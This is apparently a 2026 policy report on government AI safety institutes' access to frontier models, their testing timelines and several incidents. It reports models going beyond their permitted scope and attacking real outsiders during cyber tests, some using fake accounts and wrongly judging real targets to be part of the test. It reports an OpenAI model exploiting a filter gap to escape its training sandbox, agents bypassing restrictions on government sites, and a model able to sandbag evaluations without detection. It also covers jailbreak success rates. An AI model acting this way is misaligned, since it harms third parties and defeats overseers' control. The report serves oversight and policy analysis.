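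In an October follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations to examine the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

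Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs. The company called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reported. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because their training improved or because they knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If it is because they knew, the better results are weak evidence of how those models would behave outside a test.

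Other testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by one of its outside partners. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

AISI's incident also reduced Britain's testing capacity. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and changed how it designed them. The interruption lasted about nine weeks, longer than the six weeks the earlier time budget allows from access to decision. If a model with a sudden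 gain in hacking ability had appeared in August, the institute would have lacked some of its most relevant tests.

The new controls may make it harder to elicit a model's full capabilities. A human attacker can use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. AISI is building controls that aim to limit what agents can reach while keeping its tests realistic. Scores from before and after the change may not be fully comparable, which could make it harder to tell whether the next model is suddenly much more capable.

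## What happens when a developer, or its home government, withholds a model?

AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees to provide access, and since June 2026 the White House has had a say too. In September, AISI did not have access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released only to approved partners. British ministers said in October that early access would continue, but they had won it back by lobbying and could lose it again. The European Union can legally demand models for testing, but that power would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1. Models that companies use only in-house are even harder to examine.

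### What a developer lends

Voluntary access depends on promises between a government and each company. Britain's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not legally binding. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews in the United States, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

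Besides access through their own interface, developers can give testers versions of a model with the safeguards removed, the rules their automatic monitors apply, and lists of known weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic each described giving the two institutes such material in September 2025. OpenAI said American testers had found two new flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could combine to take over a session about half the time. The company fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said one attack the testers found had led it to restructure its safeguards.

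The developer decides when a model is ready to lend to testers and when to release it, and the testers have to fit their work in between. AISI can't postpone a launch to get another week of testing.

Developers also decide how much their launch documents reveal about outside tests. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, and the testing is described in the system card, the long safety document that OpenAI publishes with each major model. OpenAI's shorter launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), does not name any government tester.

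### Six weeks without the newest Mythos

The American government had already shown in June that it could cut off foreign users. Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after announcing them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). AISI was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, so any loss of access for British testers because of the directive lasted about six weeks at most.

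On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than its general models, without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

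Anthropic did not explain the decision. Some observers wondered whether it was a response to AISI's July findings about Mythos 5, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the two. The launch announcement suggested another possible cause, saying that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that Anthropic was working with the American government to extend access to domestic and foreign partners.

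GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. British testers therefore saw one company's strongest hacking model but not the other's in the same week. Either Washington had no general rule in early September, or it had finished with Astra but not yet with Mythos 5.1.

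The explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had examined them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

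The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched publicly on 22 September (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). AISI could still have tested these models as an ordinary customer, but it would have lost the weeks of access before launch and the chance to test without filters.

The senior official's two reasons were that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models and that American companies had made the models. The official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

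The security argument has some force. A model that is good at finding flaws will find them in American networks too, so each additional user adds risk until those networks are patched. AISI's accident in July, when agents in its tests attacked outsiders, could have strengthened the case, although the official did not cite it. But AISI normally reaches a model through the developer's interface, so giving it access creates no second copy for a spy to steal. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). If he is right, theft from the companies is a greater risk than theft through AISI.

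The official's claim of a consistent policy is harder to accept because AISI had two versions of Mythos Preview in the spring, one of them an early version. The claim could still be true if American agencies saw each model first, but nobody has published the dates that would show whether they did.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said on the record that AISI would keep its early access and that Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure it. He was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology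 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The evidence for the reversal is therefore a newspaper report and a British minister's statement. The best evidence of a return to normal would be a developer's statement that AISI had tested a particular new model before launch. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published on 23 October, covers Claude models newer than Mythos 5, but this is weak evidence because AISI can test a released model without anyone's permission.

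The episode disrupted AISI's work less than the headlines made it seem. AISI's own pause after the July accident lasted until around 1 October, so for most of September it could not have run its most relevant tests on Mythos 5.1 even with access. Both the pause and the lack of access had ended by mid-October. They would have mattered far more if Mythos 5.1 had been a large jump in capability, because testers without access to a model have to estimate its abilities from the trend.

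A rule that American agencies go first would be a smaller problem than a ban. If they took the full 30 days and AISI then needed six weeks, Britain would finish after about ten weeks, still sooner than the 17 to 30 weeks it takes open-weight models to catch up in hacking. But the developer could launch on day 31, and AISI would then do all its work after customers and attackers had the model, too late to get a flaw fixed before release.

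### How voluntary is the American scheme?

The executive order of 2 June 2026 calls its review of up to 30 days voluntary, but companies were complying before the details were settled. On 26 June, for example, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said it did so at the administration's request and that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

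The Commerce Department, which controls exports, issued the directive that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer that had just seen a rival's products taken off the market could reasonably fear a similar directive if it refused a voluntary review. This may be why Anthropic appears to have gone along with the September request, though none of the companies has said so.

*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported growing unease in early September that the administration was keeping its framework secret, and fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. Without seeing the framework, an allied government cannot tell which models it covers or when its own testers may examine them.

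Other American commitments that autumn were looser. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Butcher describes as self-regulation. In the same week as the Politico report, President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Washington's promise to share warnings with a rival is largely compatible with its request that companies make an ally's testers wait, because a warning is much less useful to an attacker than the model itself.

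On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The Straits Times mentions no deadline or legal basis for this requirement. Still, the statement is a change of tone for an administration that had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements.

### What the law can demand

Only the European Union can order a developer to hand over a frontier model for testing. Its AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission had held that power for a month when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, so it has almost no track record of using it.

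The Commission can use the power when a developer's documents leave doubts about whether it is obeying the law, or when officials want to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can then demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

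American states have chosen to require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties with a shorter reporting deadline.

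| | Can officials demand the model? | What must developers report? | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Serious incidents; documents on request | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California | No | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York | No | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Due in January 2027 |
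| US federal government | No; voluntary review of up to 30 days | Security incidents, on an unclear legal basis | Order of June 2026; incident statement of October 2026 |
| United Kingdom | No | Nothing specific to frontier models | Ministers promised a bill in 2024 but have not passed one |

The European power would probably not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because the Act covers models that a developer places on the Union's market and Anthropic had offered this one only to American organisations. The power would cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol once customers in Europe could buy them, but by then attackers could buy them too. The Act does not require approval before a launch, but developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training will pass a set amount of computing power. The notice gives officials some warning of a large new model but does not let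 them test it.

A British law based on the European one would have the same limit, and it could also conflict with American requests. AISI lost access in September because the American government had asked for the delay. If Britain had ordered Anthropic to hand over the model, the company would have had to choose between the two governments, and the American government can stop it from exporting anything at all. Britain's strongest threat would be to close its own market, but that would hurt British banks and hospitals, which need the best models to find flaws in their own systems.

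A statute would help most when a developer skips a test because it is in a hurry or expects an unflattering result. It could set a minimum testing period, protect AISI's right to publish and require a company to explain any refusal. It would also bind Google DeepMind more firmly than the other developers because its headquarters are in London, although its parent company is American.

### Does cooperation yield more than compulsion?

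The case for leaving access voluntary is that testers need the company to remove safeguards, explain how the model was built, and have engineers answer questions, even on weekends. A law can require a company to provide an interface, but it is hard to write one that requires this kind of help. A company that expects testers to pass their findings to a regulator will also have its lawyers check every document. Representative Lieu's bill responds to the same concern by banning regulatory use of shared information.

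Some evidence supports this view. The flaws that testers found in 2025, and the speed of the repairs, depended on companies opening their systems well beyond what any law required. AISI's relationship with developers also survived the embarrassing July accident, which involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI still gave AISI Astra, and Anthropic published its own investigation. Anthropic did withhold its next Mythos model five weeks after AISI discovered the accident. The White House request is the better explanation, but Anthropic has made no public statement, so outsiders cannot rule out that resentment contributed.

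The weakness of voluntary access is that it can fail for everyone at once. A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose voluntary access works for a share *v* of new models, a law would reach a share *r*, and a compelled test uncovers a share *c* of what a cooperative one would. Compulsion then uncovers more when:

c × r > v

According to press accounts, Anthropic and OpenAI released five notable models in September. AISI seems to have had early access only to Astra, so *v*, the share of models that developers lend voluntarily, was 0.2. A market-based law might have reached every model except Mythos 5.1, so *r*, the share a law reaches, would be 0.8. If a compelled test uncovers 60% as much as a voluntary one, which is a guess, compulsion scores 0.48, more than twice cooperation's 0.2. In an ordinary month, developers lend nearly every model, so *v* is close to 1 and cooperation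 scores much higher than compulsion.

The comparison changes again if the companies put the White House's wishes ahead of a foreign law. The law would then have added nothing for the four withheld models, *r* would fall to 0.2, and compulsion would score 0.12, less than cooperation's score even in its worst month. So for Britain, whether compulsion beats cooperation depends mainly on what Washington allows. The formula also counts each model equally, although missing Mythos 5.1 was worse than missing a smaller model such as Luna.

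Governments can combine legal duties with voluntary cooperation. The European and Californian laws were both in force when OpenAI lent Astra to AISI, so legal duties in one place have not ended cooperation in another. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, says the company will keep its older voluntary framework, partly because its own practices sometimes go beyond the law. However, neither law was written with AISI in mind, and AISI cannot fine anyone. Companies might be less open with a testing body that could. Keeping testers separate from enforcers, and letting the enforcers step in when access fails, would preserve most of the benefits of both approaches.

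In September OpenAI said it would work with other leading developers on common safety standards "with or without government support". It wants those standards to cover when development should slow down or stop. Even strict standards could leave governments dependent on whatever the companies chose to tell them.

Britain depends on developers for more than tests. Model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic could make up as much as two-thirds of the planned AI Biosecurity Lab's resources, and those credits are useful only while the companies keep supplying their models. Ministers also plan to use frontier AI to defend government computer systems, and two pilots have already found more than 1,000 possible weak spots, according to Stan. A dispute with one developer, or with Washington, could therefore interrupt the tests, the biology research and some of the government's computer defences at the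 same time.

### Models that stay inside the company

A model that a developer never releases poses the hardest problem, because almost every arrangement described above starts with a planned launch. OpenAI's own safeguards now begin earlier. Before staff could use Astra in-house, it had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits people set for it, and OpenAI decides what counts as a pass.

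Problems can arise well before a model is launched. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was training on a task that involved searching an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that handles internet addresses and used it to reach an outside chatbot, apparently for help with a research question. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

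OpenAI admitted that its safety case, the argument that training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. It stopped the affected run first and only later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). In November, OpenAI dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October (*Managing frontier AI risk*). It had taken a similar step in the summer, after the attack on Hugging Face and four other services, when it halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

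OpenAI made the September pause public around 25 September, about five days after the escape. TechSpot's account gives no date on which OpenAI told any government, so officials may have learned of the escape earlier or from the news. Other OpenAI incidents that year took much longer to become public.

| What OpenAI's agents did in 2026 | When | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics | June | Australian authorities in September |
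| Broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face | July | July |
| Used a German wiki forum as a message board | Summer | Weeks later |
| Went beyond their instructions while searching US federal websites | Summer | The public on 25 September; OpenAI also warned the agencies, on an unreported date |
| Reached an outside chatbot from a closed training run | 20 September | The public around 25 September |

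The Australian case is the most worrying, because the victim was a government that didn't know for about three months. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* reports that OpenAI kept the wiki incident quiet while it dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, and that it is now working on rules for disclosing such incidents. Five days is a great improvement on three months, but the company chose that timing, and a company in more trouble or less inclined to publicity could choose differently.

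Reporting laws would have added little. New York's 72-hour deadline, had it been in force, would have fallen on 23 September, two days before the public announcement. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 October, after OpenAI had restarted work. The September escape might not count as an incident under California's law, which covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An escape to consult a chatbot probably meets neither condition, though a testing institute would want to hear about such an early sign.

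California also covers in-house models by requiring the largest developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their own internal use. At the current pace of progress, the length of task that models can complete nearly doubles in that time. The summary contains the company's own judgment, and the state office that receives it does not test models. The European Act mostly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, as well as models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes.

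A law that gave outside testers access to in-house models would also have to give them records of how the models were trained and used. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to evade its monitors, could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI's staff can compare a poor result with the model's training history and records of how employees use it. A visiting tester with access only to an interface could not, and might report that a dangerous model was harmless.

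The most practical way for a government to get access is probably the one METR used in autumn 2026, when its staff worked inside Anthropic with the company's agreement. A government could ask for a permanent arrangement, like the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed, but it would still need an invitation.

OpenAI quickly and substantially tightened its controls after the pause. According to its November account, frontier training now runs with no live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. OpenAI also decided by itself when it was safe to resume, and it restarted training 11 days after the escape. Testers from a government institute who had arrived on the first day and needed two weeks would still have been working.

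## How quickly have the institutes assessed models that surprised them?

AISI published its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI took seven days to publish a joint first assessment of Kimi K3. In both cases the testers already had suitable tests and got access to the model in time. Full reports by CAISI, the American centre, usually take about a month. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which sits inside a government IT agency, took 11 weeks to assess one open-weight model, and its first run made the model look almost harmless even though it was very capable at hacking.

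The table lists public cases with usable dates. The "days" column runs from a model's release to the published assessment.

| Model | Tester | First access | Release | Published | Days | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | CAISI | On release | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | over 240 | DeepSeek models trail American ones and are easy to misuse |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | On release | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
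| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Before release, date not public | 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 | First to finish a 32-step simulated attack |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | On release | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | at most 30 | About 8 months behind the frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | On release | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | Hacks about as well as the best closed models of February |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | Before the weights came out | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | Well below the best American models |
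| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Not public | 14 August 2026, weights two weeks later | 17 September 2026 | 34 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute | Not public | As above | 30 October 2026 | 77 | More than doubled GLM-5.2's score at building attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Before release, date not public | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 | Attacks outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |

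### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release, so the six days measure how long it took to publish. The testing may have taken several weeks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the main results, which came from two kinds of test.

The first was AISI's suite of narrow hacking tasks, called capture-the-flag tasks because the hidden data is the "flag". On the harder levels, each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level task, which typically requires a specialist with at least ten years of experience. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at these tasks.

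The second was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and finished all of them in three of its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had come out only two months earlier and averaged 16 steps.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and it already had access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

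The assessment was out of date within weeks. The newer version that Anthropic supplied finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial plant, in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, because no model had finished that simulation before. AISI noted that its estimate of the frontier can change without a new model release.

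### Where the four-month figure came from

On 15 April, two days after the assessment, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that frontier capabilities were "doubling every 4 months, compared to every 8 months previously". The sentence follows a passage about Mythos, so a reader would naturally assume that Mythos had caused the change.

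AISI's own account, published in May, gives a different order of events. The institute had already cut its internal estimate to 4.7 months in February, before it reported on Mythos Preview. The letter also left out that AISI had measured the length of hacking tasks, not capabilities in general. Ministers may have had a newer figure that AISI never published, or somebody may have rounded 4.7 down to four instead of up to five.

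To estimate the doubling time, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's time horizon at an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fitted an exponential curve to the best models at each date since late 2024. In a year, time horizons grow 2.8-fold with a doubling time of 8 months, 5.9-fold with 4.7 months, and 8-fold with 4 months. Leaving out any one model keeps the pre-Mythos estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the acceleration did not depend on a single result.

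### A break in the trend, or a steeper one?

AISI declined to choose in May, with good reason. Only six of its timed tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small token budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later the same month, solved five of the six every time. On the February trend, the tasks models could complete should have become about a third longer in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The actual increase was much larger, but AISI could not say by how much.

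There is evidence of a break in the trend. In July, AISI called the gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 some of the largest it had seen since it began testing. The skill that stood out most was turning known software flaws into attacks. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores how powerful an attack it can build from each. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports scores of 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8.

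On capture-the-flag tasks in the same report, however, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported in June that sceptics had made a similar point, noting that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking benchmarks. If a rival company can reach the same level within weeks, a lucky breakthrough at one laboratory is an unlikely explanation for Mythos's performance.

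People without AISI's access could also see acceleration before April. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals. It found that offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models in that study were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both older than Mythos. AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time on METR's software tasks only from 4.2 months to 4.0.

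The later figures favour a steeper trend. If the jump had been a one-off, progress should have returned to its old pace, but METR's November estimate for software, which includes models released since, was 3.6 months. AISI's July calculation for hacking, 67 to 91 days, is weaker evidence because its data stop in April and include the jump itself. Most likely, the whole trend had steepened and Mythos Preview added a further step in building attacks from known flaws.

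AISI had foreseen the direction of this change but not its size. Two months before, it had nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time, and in March it had published results for seven models on its two simulated networks. No model had finished either network, so AISI could see at once that Mythos was better. But both of its trend lines, published or internal, were too low, and ministers admitted in their letter that progress was faster than officials had expected.

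### Open-weight models

An institute can download an open-weight model without asking anyone, so these cases are the closest measure of its own speed. The American centre was slow at first. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 in January 2025, but the centre didn't publish its first report on the company's models until 30 September. By then, downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000%.

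The findings would have been useful to anyone deciding whether to adopt the models. The most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Much of the delay in assessing R1 occurred because the centre had no instruction to evaluate Chinese models until President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It then took only about ten weeks to produce the report. The delay was shorter for the other two DeepSeek models in the report, which were newer than R1.

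After that, the centre took about a month to assess new models. CAISI reported evaluating Kimi K2 Thinking in the month of its release, and it published the results after 36 days. It was at least as quick with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a case that shows why a government might want its own tests. DeepSeek's published scores put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them used tasks that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on. AISI tested only hacking, and put V4 Pro about five months behind on short tasks and further behind on its simulated networks.

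GLM-5.2 is the best-documented case. Z.ai released it on 16 June, the centre finished its assessment on 8 July and the report appeared on 17 July, according to CAISI (2026). Staff ran the model on rented cloud chips and checked their set-up by reproducing two of the developer's own scores. Everything from downloading the model to judging the results took 22 days, slightly less than the four weeks the earlier time budget allowed for access, testing and interpretation. Publication took another nine days, during which staff were still editing, since the report gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July.

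The centre judged that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, at hacking, and GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability. AISI separately estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, which agrees well with the centre's result. The model's safeguards were inconsistent. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose.

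The two institutes gave up detail for speed with Kimi K3, publishing their assessment four days before the weights were due. The way the model was hosted let them run only some of their tests. K3's place on the American trend line came from a single benchmark, so its margin of error was wider than any other model's. Its score of 32% on ExploitBench was somewhat reassuring for defenders, but 22 days later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

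### GLM-5.3 and a misleading score

Z.ai itself announced on 14 August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about 20 days after the weights came out, and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

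On 2 October, Japan's institute reported that advanced attack-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2 and two Claude models, but GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about five weeks, so the finding was already out of date. The institute recognised that the gap between open and closed models might not last and repeated the test on GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, reports that the new model's attack-code ability was more than twice its predecessor's.

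The test was again ExploitBench, scored from 0 to 16. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61, far below its predecessor's 2.80. Staff found in the records that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never called the tool that submits an attack for scoring, so it might have written working attacks that nobody graded. The software that passed messages to the model had also been dropping most of the model's earlier reasoning. The institute changed three settings together and ran both GLM models again.

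| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks where it reached the most serious level of attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, first run | 0.61 | not reported |
| GLM-5.3, corrected | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2, corrected | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |

The corrected score is nearly 14 times the first one. The corrected run cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours of machine time, so computing can explain only a few of the 77 days between the announcement and the result. Most of the other days passed before the institute turned to the new model or while it was finding out what had gone wrong.

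The staff caught the error because the new model had done worse than the one it replaced, while outsiders were already reporting that the new model was dangerous. CAISI's habit of first reproducing a developer's own score guards against some errors of this kind, but not all, because a set-up that works for a science quiz can break down over a 300-step task.

The corrected score also helps to show how quickly open models can match the April jumps, a question AISI's July estimate had left open. GLM-5.3's 8.34 is 52% of the maximum, and CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on the same benchmark. The two institutes' set-ups differ, but they gave GLM-5.2 almost identical scores (21.0% and 21.4%), so a rough comparison is fair. On this skill, an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview about 143 days (20 weeks) after Anthropic announced it. AISI had measured a lag of 17 to 30 weeks for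 ordinary progress, so the jump was apparently no harder to copy than other advances.

Scores on ExploitBench exaggerate the danger in some ways. The flaws are already public, so a model may have seen the fixes, or even finished attacks, during training. The test also runs V8 alone, without the other protections of a real browser. However, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that had chosen to restrict its own model, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability broadly agrees with theirs.

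### Why the dates can mislead

Outsiders see only what an institute chooses to publish. AISI tested open-weight models through most of 2025 but kept the results internal until July 2026. It may have assessed R1 within weeks. The long delay in the table is therefore a delay in publication, and British ministers may have had the results as soon as they were ready.

The American centre publishes even more selectively. On NIST's list of its publications, every assessment of a named model since OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 has been of a Chinese model. The centre tests American models too, because its GLM-5.2 report includes scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off. But those scores appear only as comparisons, and outsiders can't tell how long after first access the centre obtained them or whether it warned anyone.

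The measured time for an assessment depends on the starting date, which developers control. CAISI took 34 days to assess GLM-5.3 counting from Z.ai's announcement, but about 20 counting from the release of the weights. Anthropic could make AISI look faster by announcing a model a week later. For closed models, an accurate measure would run from first access to the first briefing of officials, but neither AISI nor the companies publish those dates.

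Failures are also the cases most likely to be missing from the table. Mythos 5.1 has no row because AISI had no access to it. If an institute tested a model badly and wrongly judged it safe, the case would look like a quick success, and this nearly happened in Japan. Undetected mistakes therefore make the institutes look more reliable than they were, although unpublished results make them look slower. Nine rows are also too few for a useful average.

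### Dangers without a ready test

Every fast assessment in the table relied on tests that existed before the model. AISI had built The Last Ones, and CAISI could reuse ExploitBench. Building new tests takes months. In its April assessment of Mythos Preview, AISI said it would develop simulated networks with active defenders, because undefended ones would soon be too easy. The Kimi K3 assessment, 101 days later, still relied on a network without active defenders.

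The GPT-6 Astra row gives a better estimate of how long it takes to develop a test after a surprise. On 28 September, 62 days after discovering the July incident, AISI published a new evaluation of how often a model attacks outside software projects in simulation. According to AISI's publication list, Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute was rebuilding its secure test environment in the same weeks, so a team with no other work might have been faster. But complete records of the behaviour they wanted to reproduce gave its staff an unusually good start.

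Nearly all the surprises so far have also been in hacking, where software can check within seconds whether an attack works. Biology has no equivalent check. The American centre's biology test for GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. To learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon, testers have to compare people working with and without it, which is called measuring uplift. The centre's guidance on how to do that was still a draft at the end of 2026, open for comment until 22 February 2027.

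Testers of a model with a sudden gain in biology would therefore have no score for its predecessor on the right test and perhaps no outside reports. If their first run went wrong as Japan's did, they would have much less reason to doubt the reassuring score.

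## Do the findings reach decision-makers in time?

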